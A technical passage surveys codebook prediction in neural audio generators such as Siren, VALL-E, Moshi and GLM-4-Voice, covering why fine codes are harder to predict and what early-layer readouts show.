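An early layer's fine codes could be bad because fine codes are hard to predict at every layer, including the last. The most detailed evidence comes from *Language Model Based Text-to-Audio Generation*, the 2025 paper that introduced Siren, which generates everyday sounds from text descriptions. The paper examines why the output of such generators stops improving as codebooks are added, even though the codec's reconstructions become more faithful.

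The model trained for this experiment was a version of AudioGen, an older sound-effects model from Meta. Like MusicGen, it has one shared transformer with an output head for each codebook, but it uses the parallel pattern. Its codec, a version of DAC, had twelve codebooks, compared with MusicGen's four. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 100,000 ten-second clips.

### Four measurements

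The researchers first compared the vectors that the codec chose from each codebook for the same clip, averaged over time. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Most values were close to 0, but neighbouring codebooks at the very start or end of the stack scored a little higher.

They then looked at the gradients that the heads send into the transformer's last layer. A gradient is the direction of weight change that would raise a loss fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The angles between the gradients of different heads were around 90 degrees.

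The third measurement used a small classifier for each codebook, trained to sort sounds into 15 categories using only that codebook's vectors. Accuracy fell from the early codebooks to the later ones, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the first DAC codebook alone retains much of the content of a piece of music.

Finally, they plotted the training loss of each head. The heads for later codebooks improved more slowly and ended at a higher loss.

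The paper connects these results in two causal chains. In the first, perpendicular vectors make the heads pull the shared transformer in different directions, so it cannot fit all twelve codebooks well. In the second, later codebooks contain less meaning and are therefore harder to learn. During generation, the model then feeds the badly learned codes back into its context, a mismatch with training called exposure bias.

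### Do perpendicular vectors cause conflicting training?

The link from perpendicular vectors to conflicting training is doubtful because RVQ should produce nearly perpendicular vectors anyway. If each codebook entry is the average of the vectors assigned to it, the leftover errors for that entry average to zero, so the next codebook's vectors should have little tendency to point in the entry's direction or its opposite.

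Two codes can also depend completely on each other even when their vectors are perpendicular. Suppose the coarse entries are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the fine entries are (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), so every coarse vector is perpendicular to every fine one. If (0, 0.3) always follows (1, 0), and (0, −0.3) always follows (−1, 0), the coarse code fully determines the fine code.

More importantly, the output heads predict row numbers, not vectors. If an engineer rotated every vector in the second codebook by 90 degrees and had the codec decoder reverse the rotation before adding up the codebooks' vectors, the cosine similarities would change, but the codes and the heads' targets would not. Siren's transformers take codebook vectors as input, but through learned projections that could compensate for such a rotation. So perpendicular vectors cannot by themselves explain why the heads' gradients diverge.

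An angle of 90 degrees is also not a conflict. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the loss of head $a$, the loss of head $b$ changes as follows:

$$
L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b
$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared weights, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the two gradients. At 90 degrees the dot product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is zero, so a step that improves head $a$ neither helps nor harms head $b$. The step would harm head $b$ only if the angle were wider. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of components are almost always close to perpendicular, so the measured angles may only mean that the heads have little in common.

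Sharing a transformer can still slow training. If the twelve heads' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a combined step of fixed length reduces each head's loss at 1/√12, or about 29%, of the rate of a step devoted to that head alone. With two heads the figure is 71%. This slowdown would not prevent the model from eventually fitting all the codes.

*StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the content of the codes matters more than their geometry. It compares two RVQ tokenizers at the same frame rate. In one, all the codebooks encode a representation trained to preserve lyrics, spectrum and harmony. In the other, only the first codebook does so, and the rest encode acoustic detail left over from a separate encoder. A test language model predicted the first tokenizer's codes more reliably. Both tokenizers quantize residuals,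 so their vectors are probably about equally perpendicular, but the report gives no cosines. It also gives no losses per codebook, and the company's own music experts judged the sound quality.

Some developers keep the fine codes' gradients away from the main transformer. In the speech generator described in *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), a small extra network predicts 15 of the 16 codes in each frame. During the main generation stage of training, the loss on those 15 codes updates only the small network. It reaches the main transformer only in the final stage. The design reflects a concern about interference but does not test whether it occurs.

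It also doesn't follow that codes with less meaning are harder to predict. A code that never changed would contain no information about the type of sound, yet it would be trivial to predict. Low classification accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a code is hard to predict. The loss curves are direct evidence that the fine codes were harder for this model to predict, whatever the reason.

### What splitting the transformer changed

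Siren replaces the shared transformer with six smaller ones, each predicting the codes of two neighbouring codebooks. All six receive the codes of earlier frames. Each also has a small decoder that takes in the codes already chosen for the current frame, so later codes in that frame can depend on earlier ones.

*Language Model Based Text-to-Audio Generation* compares this design with three single-transformer versions. The loss ratio is the loss on the twelfth codebook divided by the loss on the first.

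| Design | Average loss | Loss ratio | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer, independent heads | 1.19 | 1.95 | 4.09 |
| One transformer, codes of a frame predicted in sequence | 0.88 | 2.17 | 4.19 |
| One transformer, each code conditioned on the sum of the earlier ones | 0.80 | 2.15 | 3.88 |
| Six transformers, with the same conditioning on the sum | 0.29 | 1.55 | 1.44 |

With independent heads, the twelfth codebook has almost twice the loss of the first. Predicting the codes in sequence lowers the average loss by about a quarter but raises the ratio of the twelfth codebook's loss to the first's, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean that the fine codes are predicted less accurately. For example, if the loss rose in a straight line across the twelve codebooks, the first codebook's loss would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.56 and the twelfth's from 1.57 to 1.20.

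Most of the improvement came from splitting the transformer, and the effect grew with the number of parts while the total size stayed about the same. The Fréchet distance on another feature network fell from 25.18 with one transformer to 23.89 with two, 15.90 with four and 12.09 with six. However, a single transformer of 3.3 billion parameters reached 11.12. It probably also had more training data, since the paper pairs its larger Siren model with 436,000 clips. If a bigger shared transformer can score this well, the twelve prediction tasks are not fundamentally incompatible.

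The losses are surprisingly low. Assuming natural-logarithm units, an average of 0.29 is equivalent to choosing among 1.3 equally likely codes, compared with 56 for the smallest MusicGen. But these are training losses, and with 150,000 steps of at least 24 clips each, training went through the 100,000 clips at least 36 times. A model that partly memorizes its clips can predict fine codes that would be unpredictable in a new recording, so the ratio of 1.55 may understate how much harder fine codes are to predict in unfamiliar sound. Memorization alone would not explain the better FAD, which was measured on a separate test set.

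The researchers also used reinforcement learning to adjust the transformer for the first two codebooks, rewarding audio that matched its text description. The Fréchet distance improved from 12.09 to 10.65, and the CLAP score from 17.07 to 24.18. When they adjusted the transformer for the last two codebooks instead, the CLAP score reached only 18.31. They attribute this to the last codes carrying little meaning. A reward for matching a description would also barely increase when the texture improved.

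### The split model that could not generate

One version of Siren had six transformers but no conditioning between the codes of a frame. According to the paper, its transformers could fit their own codes in training, but the model could not generate, so the results table has no scores for it. When each code was conditioned on the previous one, the model worked and reached a Fréchet distance of 14.66. Conditioning on the sum of all previous codes improved this to 12.09.

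In this published case, codes learned separately did not combine into usable audio, the same kind of failure as the mixtures in the three-codebook example. Independent draws cannot fully explain the failure, because the ordinary AudioGen model also draws its twelve codes independently, and it produced usable, if poor, audio with a Fréchet distance of 29.65.

A possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that heads on a shared transformer make similar errors. Suppose a sound could continue equally well as A or B, but a shared transformer is biased towards A, so each of its twelve heads picks A's code with 90% probability. All twelve codes then belong to the same continuation in about 28% of frames. If three of six separate transformers are biased towards A and the other three are equally biased towards B, all twelve codes belong to the same continuation in only about one frame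 in a million.

Other causes may have contributed. The model fed its own codes back in, so bad frames could have made later ones worse. The paper does not describe what the failed output sounded like. A version with twelve transformers, one per codebook, also failed, even though it had conditioning. The researchers attribute that failure to the small size of each transformer.

The result matters for trained readouts because, with a separate translating map for each codebook, every map may predict its own codes fairly well while the combined frames still decode to noise. This risk is greater with the parallel pattern than with MusicGen's delay pattern.

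### Late resolution and lasting uncertainty

That fine codes are hard to predict does not mean that the network determines them late. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- **Late resolution:** the network narrows down the fine codes only in its last layers.
- **Lasting uncertainty:** the fine codes stay uncertain even at the last layer, because many textures suit the same music.

The hiss of a cymbal is an example of lasting uncertainty. The music so far may determine when the cymbal sounds and how loud it is, but countless versions of the hiss would be equally acceptable. If layer 12 already gives each version the right probability, later layers cannot improve the prediction, even though many codes remain plausible.

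One could tell the claims apart by measuring entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, at each layer:

$$
H_{\ell,q} = -\sum_k p_{\ell,q}(k) \log_2 p_{\ell,q}(k)
$$

Here $p_{\ell,q}(k)$ is the probability that a trained readout of layer $\ell$ gives to entry $k$ of codebook $q$. For MusicGen, the value can range from 0 to 11 bits. The following numbers are invented to show what the curves could look like:

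| Readout after layer | Coarse code | Fine code, late resolution | Fine code, lasting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 18 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 22 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the model resolves the fine code late, the code's curve stays near the maximum and drops steeply at the end, whereas if the model remains uncertain, the curve levels off early at a high value. Both could be true, in which case the curve would stay near 11 until layer 18 and then fall only to 8.

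A readout can have low entropy and still be wrong, so the researcher should also measure how far each layer's probabilities are from the last layer's. In the lasting-uncertainty column, that distance could be close to zero from layer 12 onward.

For the fine codes in the lasting-uncertainty column, the full MusicGen's predictions would be just as uncertain as those from its layer 12, yet its music sounds fine. Lasting uncertainty therefore cannot by itself explain why an early layer sounds worse than the last one, but late resolution could.

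*Language Model Based Text-to-Audio Generation* does not settle which claim is true. It reports training losses from the output heads and the gradients that reach the last layer, neither of which shows at what depth the network resolves a code. A loss ratio of 1.95 would fit any fine-code curve that ends above the coarse-code curve.

### How predictable each codebook is in other models

Compression research provides independent measurements of each codebook's predictability. A codec can save space by using a transformer to predict the next codes and giving likely codes shorter bit strings. *Benchmarking Neural Speech Compression from a Rate-Distortion Perspective* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal length as $-\log_2 p$ bits for a code with probability $p$. The size of the compressed codes therefore measures how unpredictable they are.

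Jenrungrot, Chinen and colleagues (2023), in *LMCodec*, did this for a speech codec with twelve codebooks of 1,024 entries, so an uncompressed code takes 10 bits. Their transformer predicts one code at a time, with all earlier frames and the coarser codes of the same frame in its context. They report total bitrates for different numbers of codebooks. Subtracting one total from the next gives the approximate cost of each code:

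| Codebooks | Bits per code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 6.2 |
| 5 and 6 | 7.0 |
| 7 and 8 | 7.1 |
| 9 and 10 | 7.4 |
| 11 and 12 | 7.9 |

The last codes are about 1.5 times as unpredictable as the first, even when the model is given all the coarser codes. The figures come from test recordings, so memorization is much less of a concern than with Siren. They are averages of the model's own uncertainty, but compressing the real codes took almost the same number of bits, so the model's confidence was about right.

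EnCodec, the codec behind MusicGen, shows the same pattern. In *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), which introduced it, a small transformer compressed the codes for speech and music from 1.5 to 0.9 kilobits per second at the lowest setting and from 12 to 8.9 at the highest. The codes that make up the first 1.5 kilobits per second therefore shrink to 60% of their original size, while those that raise the rate from 6 to 12 shrink, by subtraction, only to 80%. The paper suggests that the transformer may be too small to model all the codebooks together. If so, a larger model would predict the fine codes better, and some of their apparent uncertainty would be due to the transformer's size.

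Part of the difference comes from how unevenly each codebook's entries are used, before a model uses any context. Xu and colleagues separate this source of possible reduction in bits from dependence between codes. In the speech tokenizer of *BiMTokenizer* (2026), the entropy of code use was about 81% of its maximum in the first codebook and above 94% in the other four. With 1,024 entries per codebook, that would be about 8.1 bits for the first and at least 9.4 for each of the others, so the first would be easier to predict even from code frequencies alone. Training also pushed the first codebook toward linguistic content, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary RVQ codec.

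LMCodec also shows that the uncertainty can matter little to a listener. It transmits only the coarse codes, and a second transformer generates the fine ones. Reported code prediction accuracy was only 9% to 16%, but a version that received eight real codes per frame and generated the other four sounded about as good as the original codec with all twelve. Even a version that received only the first code produced a reasonable human voice, with some babbling. Jenrungrot and colleagues conclude that the model does not need to predict the correct fine codes to produce reasonable audio.

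In Schmidt-Traub and colleagues' DAC listening test, by contrast, fine codes from a classifier made the sound worse than leaving them out. One likely reason for the difference is that LMCodec generates each fine code with the previous ones in its context, so the codes can be consistent with each other. This is only an inference, because the codecs and training also differed. If it is right, an early layer could choose quite different fine codes from the full model and its output could still sound acceptable, as long as those codes suited its coarse codes and each other.

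## Moshi and VALL-E: fine codes predicted by a second network

LMCodec's second transformer predicts fine codes that match the coarse ones, and many speech generators work similarly. Schmidt-Traub and colleagues say the usual approach to RVQ codes is to generate the first codebook with a large model and the rest with a separate, smaller one. The large model's layers then cover only part of the way from coarse to fine, so an early-layer readout means something different than in MusicGen.

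### VALL-E: a second model that takes codes as input

An early example is VALL-E, a text-to-speech system from Microsoft. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. It takes the text as phonemes (speech sounds) and a three-second sample of the voice to imitate. Its codec is a version of EnCodec with 75 frames per second and eight codebooks of 1,024 entries.

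VALL-E has two transformers of 12 layers each. The first generates the codes of the first codebook one after another, 750 of them for ten seconds of speech. When it has finished, the second adds the other seven codebooks in seven passes, each of which predicts one codebook for all frames at once:

$$
p\!\left(z^{(2:8)} \mid z^{(1)}, x, \tilde{z}\right) = \prod_{q=2}^{8} p\!\left(z^{(q)} \mid z^{(<q)}, x, \tilde{z}\right)
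$$

Here $z^{(q)}$ is the clip's full sequence of codes from codebook $q$, $x$ is the phoneme sequence, and $\tilde{z}$ is the sequence of codes for the voice sample.

The second model never receives a hidden state from the first, so an early-layer readout of the first model can supply one row of codes and the second model can fill in the other seven as usual. Only one output head has to decode unfamiliar hidden states, and wrong fine codes never go back into the first model. VALL-E also shares this head's weights with the input embeddings, as in GPT-2, so a layer that has barely changed its input should tend to decode to the latest input code. Repeating one code 75 times a second would probably produce a held or buzzing sound instead of random noise, but nobody appears to have tested this.

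Wang and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the first row. They computed the word error rate and scored the generated voice's similarity to the sample on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Source of the first codes | Other input to the second model | Word error rate | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | None | 19.6% | 0.518 |
| Real recording | Phonemes | 3.0% | 0.541 |
| Real recording | Phonemes and voice sample | 2.8% | 0.732 |
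| First model | Phonemes and voice sample | 5.9% | 0.585 |
| First model, without the voice sample | Phonemes and voice sample | 5.9% | 0.236 |

Real recordings scored 2.2% and 0.754. The second model comes close to those values when given real first codes and both kinds of other input, so most of VALL-E's remaining errors originate in the first model. The last row shows how strongly the first codes constrain the rest. Similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236 even though the second model still had the voice sample. Part of this drop may come directly from the first codes, since the first codebook contributes the most to the decoded sound whatever the other seven add.

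The first two rows use identical first codes, and adding only phonemes cuts the error rate from 19.6% to 3.0%. So if an early layer of VALL-E decoded to intelligible words, some of the intelligibility could come from the second model, which has the text as input.

### One frame of Moshi

Moshi is a dialogue system from the research lab Kyutai that listens and speaks at the same time. It uses the Mimi codec, which has 12.5 frames per second and eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024). A large Temporal Transformer, with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 components, runs once per 80-millisecond frame. A small Depth Transformer, with 6 layers and hidden states of 1,024 components, runs over the codes within each step.

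Every step covers 17 parallel streams: a text transcript of Moshi's own speech, eight codebooks for Moshi's voice and eight for the user's. In the final model, the seven fine codes of a frame come one step after its first code. Frame 10 therefore takes two steps:

1. At step 10, the Temporal Transformer receives the sum of 17 embeddings from step 9 and computes the hidden state $z_{10}$.
2. A linear head turns $z_{10}$ into scores for 32,000 text tokens, and the system samples one.
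3. The Depth Transformer combines $z_{10}$ with the embedding of that text token and predicts the first code of frame 10.
4. It goes on to predict codes 2 to 8 of frame 9, one at a time, using $z_{10}$ and the codes it has already produced in this step.
5. At step 11, the input to the Temporal Transformer includes the first code of frame 10. The new state $z_{11}$ yields a text token and the first code of frame 11.
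6. The Depth Transformer then predicts codes 2 to 8 of frame 10, and the Mimi decoder can turn the complete frame into sound.

The user's codes come from the microphone. Moshi also learned to predict them in training, but the system ignores those predictions during a conversation.

This schedule resembles MusicGen's partial delay, but the Depth Transformer makes each fine code depend on the previous ones, whereas MusicGen drew them independently. Défossez and colleagues compared the two methods under two schedules and report the perplexity, averaged over the codebooks:

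| Schedule | Separate output heads | Depth Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Each codebook one step after the previous one | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| Codebooks 2 to 8 together, two steps after the first | 135.4 | 36.8 |

The values are comparable only within a row. With the fully staggered schedule, the second network hardly helps, but the last code arrives so late that the theoretical latency is 640 milliseconds, too long for conversation. When seven fine codes are due at once, separate heads have more than three times the perplexity of the second network, the Depth Transformer, or about 1.9 bits more per code. The Depth Transformer's additional layers are unlikely to be the main reason, because they made little difference in the first row. The fine codes depend on each other, so a generator has to either spread them over successive steps or predict them in sequence within a step.

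Developers still use both solutions. *UniTok-Audio* (2025) predicts four codebooks with one transformer and a delay pattern. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on speech models that builds on Moshi, describes the sequence above, in which the Temporal Transformer predicts text and the Depth Transformer predicts eight audio codes. According to *DyaPlex* (2026), PersonaPlex, another conversational model based on Moshi, keeps its 32 layers, 4,096 components and 17 streams.

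### A first codebook trained to carry linguistic content

The first code in MusicGen's codec is a rough version of the sound, whereas Mimi's first code is trained to capture general features of speech. One training loss pushes the vectors of Mimi's first codebook, after a linear projection, to point in the same direction as the output of WavLM, a network that learned such features from recordings.

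Défossez and colleagues tested the result with the ABX error rate, which measures how often a speech sound such as "beg" lies closer to a similar one such as "bag" than to another "beg". The rate was 23.3% without WavLM and 6.5% with it, but the WavLM loss reduced the audio quality. The researchers suspect that the later codebooks had to correct a first code chosen for its phonetic content rather than its closeness to the sound. They therefore moved the first codebook out of the stack and placed it alongside an ordinary seven-codebook RVQ, and the codec adds the two outputs. The average listener rating rose from 57.8 to 64.0 out of 100, though the ABX error also rose slightly, to 8.1%.

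In Moshi, then, the first code mostly carries what someone says, and the fine codes mostly carry how it sounds. The separation is imperfect, since Sadok and colleagues found considerable linguistic content in Mimi's later codebooks too. They suggest that the low frame rate may be responsible, because each frame spans several of the speech units they used for comparison.

Moshi's training also favours the first codebook, whose codes have a weight of 100 in the loss, while each fine code has a weight of 1. All the fine codes together carry about 7% of the weight on audio, and only about 3% of the total weight, because the text stream counts as much as all the audio combined. Défossez and colleagues report, without giving measurements, that the losses for different codebooks conflicted in early experiments, the same problem that Siren's developers described. Raising the first codebook's weight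 made the generated speech more intelligible, but it also means that training puts relatively little pressure on the Temporal Transformer to arrange its hidden states to help predict the fine codes.

### Reading out an early layer through the Depth Transformer

Unlike MusicGen's transformer, Moshi's main transformer has a direct output only for text. Hugging Face calls this part of Moshi strictly a classic text language model. For audio, even the last state $z_s$ must pass through the second network:

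$$
\text{text: } \mathrm{Lin}(z_s), \qquad \text{audio: } \mathrm{Tr}_{\mathrm{Depth}}(z_s, V_{s,1}, \dots, V_{s,k-1})
$$

Here $V_{s,1}$ is the text token of step $s$, and the other $V$ are the codes that the Depth Transformer has already predicted in that step. An early-layer readout replaces $z_s$ with the hidden state after an earlier layer. The Depth Transformer learned to use only last-layer states, so this replacement creates the same mismatch as it does for an output head, but the consequences are harder to predict. If an early state lacks a constant offset, each of a linear head's scores shifts by a fixed amount. The Depth Transformer's six nonlinear layers can turn the same missing offset into different errors depending on the rest of the state, and each wrong code then becomes input for predicting the next code.

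Like Moshi, the text model Huginn passes its output through a trained module, in its case two transformer blocks, before the final head. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's intermediate states both with the head alone and through the module. Moshi's intermediate states can be decoded into audio codes only the second way, through the Depth Transformer, unless a researcher trains new heads. One could also keep the Depth Transformer and fit a translating map in front of it, much like a tuned lens.

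Without such a map, an early layer could fail in two ways. The Depth Transformer is a small language model for the codes within a step, and it may output a plausible set of codes even when the state contains nothing useful, much like the text decoder that Langedijk and colleagues fed with noise. Each 80-millisecond frame of Moshi's audio might then resemble speech, even though the sequence of frames made no sense. Alternatively, the unfamiliar state could make the Depth Transformer produce noise. A simple control would be to give the Depth Transformer last-layer states from unrelated moments of a conversation. If audio decoded from layer 12 sounded no better than this control, its apparent coherence would come from the Depth Transformer.

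The closest available evidence favours noise. Défossez and colleagues compressed Moshi by rounding its weights to fewer bits, generated 500 samples per version, and checked for audio artifacts by measuring how varied the output tokens were. In the better of their two formats, 95.7% of the segments were free of detected artifacts at 4 bits, about the same as without compression. The share fell to 80.7% at 3 bits and 45.4% at 2 bits, where 40.9% of the segments had a noisy voice. Leaving the second network, the Depth Transformer, uncompressed while compressing the first did not significantly improve the sound.

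The comparison is limited because rounding disturbs all 32 layers, while an early-layer readout skips the last ones and leaves the rest unchanged. At 3 bits, the artifacts also became more frequent as generation went on, so feedback may have contributed.

### What one wrong first code changes

Suppose that an early layer of Moshi gives a wrong first code for frame 10 in a free-running readout. The error then spreads in three stages:

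| Step | Where the wrong code goes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Depth Transformer | Codes 2 to 8 of frame 9 |
| 11 | Temporal Transformer, as input | Codes 2 to 8 of frame 10, the next text token and the first code of frame 11 |
| 12 onward | Context | All later frames, for up to 3,000 steps or four minutes |

Schmidt-Traub and colleagues likewise warn that one misprediction in an early codebook propagates to the later ones. When researchers overwrote Mimi's first codebook in finished recordings, the other seven codes did not change. Moshi, however, predicts those codes to fit the wrong first code, so the result is probably a clearly pronounced wrong sound, as long as the states are good enough for the Depth Transformer to work properly.

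In a teacher-forced readout, the fine codes of frame 10 would match the full model's first code rather than the one read from the early layer, as in MusicGen. This mismatch should degrade Mimi's audio less, because its first codebook is outside the residual stack.

The table also shows that the Depth Transformer handles only part of the coarse-to-fine order. Because of the delay, the first code of frame 10 can influence that frame's fine codes only through the Temporal Transformer. Défossez and colleagues introduced the delay partly so that this larger network could model the relationship. Reading out layer 12 of the Temporal Transformer would leave only 12 layers to model it, while the complete Depth Transformer would still model the links among codes 2 to 8.

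### Why layer depth and codebook level can come apart

Because MusicGen's four heads share one hidden state, it is reasonable to ask whether its layers prepare the coarse code first and the fine codes later. The three designs give that question different meanings:

| | MusicGen | VALL-E | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes decoded directly from the main transformer's last state | All four codebooks | First codebook | None, only text |
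| Where fine codes are linked to the first code | Same transformer, at later steps | Second model | Temporal Transformer, one step later |
| Where fine codes are linked to each other | Same transformer, at later steps | Second model | Depth Transformer |

VALL-E's first model never predicts the fine codes, so studying its layers cannot show when those codes take shape. Moshi predicts fine codes last by design, but this order is little evidence of when information about them appears in layers 1 to 32. A middle layer may already contain all the information about the fine codes that the last layer passes on.

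The order could even be reversed. A speaker's voice and the acoustics of a room stay much the same throughout a conversation, so early layers might be able to copy them from the context, while choosing the next word may take many more layers. A middle layer would then decode to the right voice saying the wrong words. If layers worked from the first codebook to the last, we would expect the opposite. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for MusicGen also applies to Moshi.

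### What researchers have read from the layers

No published experiment appears to have decoded the early layers of VALL-E, Moshi or a similar two-network generator to audio, so these predictions are untested. Researchers have used intermediate states for other purposes. *DyaPlex* feeds the hidden states of all 32 PersonaPlex layers into a model that generates body movements for two people in conversation. That model learns to use the states during training, so it does not depend on the Depth Transformer. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) uses the logit lens and trained probes to look for words in the hidden states of another kind of speech model.

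The most relevant study is *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026), which applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex. While PersonaPlex was silent and a user was asking it to "explain their pros and cons", its middle layers decoded to predictions of the user's next words. After "explain" they gave "why" and "how", and after "pros" they gave "and". When PersonaPlex was speaking, the decoded tokens followed its own output instead.

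For audio, Chang and colleagues measured the probability of the correct code from the first codebook. Over 100 conversations, the internal layers gave the user's next code a high probability while the user was speaking, and this probability dropped quickly once the user stopped. The final layers instead favoured PersonaPlex's own codes throughout, because the model has to output something at every step, even if it is only silence.

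This adds a possible cause of bad readouts that MusicGen does not have. A middle layer of a conversational model may hold a good prediction of the user's speech when a researcher is trying to decode the model's own. Even a perfectly fitted readout could then produce a fragment of what the user was about to say, or an incoherent mixture of that and silence. Moshi is trained on both speakers' codes, so a careful experiment would decode both sets of codebooks and compare each with the corresponding speech.

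## Early exit in GLM-4-Voice and Step-Audio 2

In a generator that outputs a single stream of codes, middle layers can decode to natural-sounding audio. *SPAR-K* showed this in the speech model GLM-4-Voice by decoding its middle layers with a separate output head trained for each layer. But feeding an early layer's codes back into the model made the speech much worse.

The researchers wanted to save computation through early exit, which means stopping at a middle layer. For text models, *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) proposed stopping as soon as a layer's confidence passes a threshold. Early exit could save more in speech models, since about 80% of the tokens in the replies the researchers generated were codes and the rest were text.

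### What the codes carry

GLM-4-Voice, from Zhipu.AI, and Step-Audio 2, from StepFun, are transformers that hold spoken conversations. Both alternate between text tokens and codes for the spoken version of that text. GLM-4-Voice outputs 13 text tokens and then 26 codes, about two seconds of sound. Step-Audio-2-mini, a smaller version of Step-Audio 2, outputs one text token and then four codes.

Neither model uses a neural audio codec in the strict sense, because the decoder was trained separately from the encoder and quantizer. In *GLM-4-Voice*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) inserted a quantizer with one codebook into the middle of the speech recognizer Whisper's encoder and trained the result to transcribe speech. The upper part of the recognizer receives only the quantized vectors, so the codes have to carry the words, but nothing in this training encourages them to carry the speaker's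 voice. Zeng and colleagues say the codes retain semantic information and part of the acoustic information.

Step-Audio 2 takes its audio codes from the tokenizer of CosyVoice 2, a text-to-speech system (*Step-Audio 2 Technical Report*, 2025). Du, Wang and colleagues (*CosyVoice 2*, 2024) built that tokenizer in a similar way from another speech recognizer, but with finite scalar quantization. Eight components with three levels each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible codes, which is consistent with the roughly 6,600 audio tokens StepFun added to its model's vocabulary.

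| | MusicGen | GLM-4-Voice | Step-Audio-2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Codes per second | 200 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Bits per second | 2,200 | 175 | About 317 |
| Training goal of the codes | Rebuild the sound | Transcribe speech | Transcribe speech |

### A decoder that supplies the voice

With so few bits, the decoder has to generate most of the sound itself. Du and colleagues use flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a mel spectrogram, which is a chart of how much energy a sound has in each frequency band over time. In training, the method mixes noise $X_0$ with a real spectrogram $X_1$:

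$$
X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,X_1
$$

A network receives the mixture and learns to predict $X_1 - X_0$, the direction from the noise to the real spectrogram. It also receives the codes, a vector describing the speaker, and part of the real spectrogram. To generate speech, the system starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps. A second network, called a vocoder, turns the finished spectrogram into a waveform.

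Zeng and colleagues adopted the decoder design of the first CosyVoice and fine-tuned their version on high-quality recordings of a single speaker. *VoxServe* (2026), a paper on software for running speech models, lists flow matching and the HiFi-GAN vocoder for both GLM-4-Voice and Step-Audio-2-mini.

Zeng and colleagues compared speech rebuilt by GLM-4-Voice's decoder with speech from Mimi, Moshi's codec, which has over six times the bitrate. The word error rates were almost equal (8.43% and 8.36%). GLM-4-Voice's output seems to sound more natural but less like the original recording. It scored higher on MOSNet, an automatic measure of naturalness (3.39 against 2.89), but lower on VisQOL, which measures similarity to the original (2.52 against 2.82).

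This kind of flow-matching decoder may hide errors that EnCodec's decoder would make audible. Each frame has only one code, so codes within a frame can't contradict each other, and the flow-matching network is trained to produce spectrograms of clean speech. Wrong codes might therefore produce a clear voice saying the wrong thing. This is an inference from the design.

### Middle layers with the correct context

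The researchers left the speech models frozen and trained the new heads on 18,000 examples from a collection of spoken dialogues. The head for layer $\ell$ learned to reproduce the probabilities of the last layer $L$:

$$
\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{v} p_L(v \mid y_{<t}) \log p_\ell(v \mid y_{<t})\right]
$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is everything generated so far. The tuned lens serves the same purpose but keeps the original head.

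For the teacher-forced test, GLM-4-Voice first generated complete replies with all 40 layers. The researchers then took the code that a middle layer predicted at every speech step and decoded these codes to audio. They scored the audio with UTMOS-v2, a network that predicts how listeners would rate speech on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Layer | Codes that match the last layer's | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
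| 16 | 19.14% | 2.922 |
| 21 | 22.13% | 2.905 |
| 26 | 32.83% | 2.978 |
| 31 | 39.57% | 2.985 |
| 36 | 46.21% | 2.996 |
| 40 | 100% | 3.004 |

At layer 16, more than 80% of the codes differed from the full model's, but the predicted rating was only 0.08 lower, and the researchers describe the audio as similar. Text tokens from the middle layers, however, did not form coherent sentences.

The mismatched codes may have been close alternatives, like the different codes a codec can produce for the same sound. Yanuka, Dixon and colleagues tested this idea in *Principled Coarse-Grained Acceptance for Speculative Decoding in Speech* (2025), using LLaSA-8B, a text-to-speech model with a single codebook of 65,536 entries. They grouped codes whose embeddings in the model point in similar directions, then replaced codes in finished speech with random members of the same group. Replacing 91.4% of the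 codes raised the word error rate by only 0.007 (0.7 percentage points, if the rate is given as a fraction). *SPAR-K* counts only exact matches, so it is unknown whether GLM-4-Voice's middle layers choose equally close alternatives.

The text probably helped too, because the words to be spoken are usually already in GLM-4-Voice's context when it predicts a code. An early layer then only has to determine how to pronounce them, whereas for a text token it has to predict the next word.

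### How much the trained heads contributed

The researchers argue that the original head cannot be used directly on earlier layers, and they report no scores for that use. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the trained heads improved the audio.

Evidence from similar models suggests that the original head would do badly. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* applied the untrained logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter model whose vocabulary contains both text tokens and speech codes. As the model processed speech, the head gave most of the probability to speech codes in layers 0 to 2, to text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and to speech codes again only in layers 26 to 28. An untrained readout of a middle layer would therefore mostly return text tokens, which a speech decoder cannot turn into sound.

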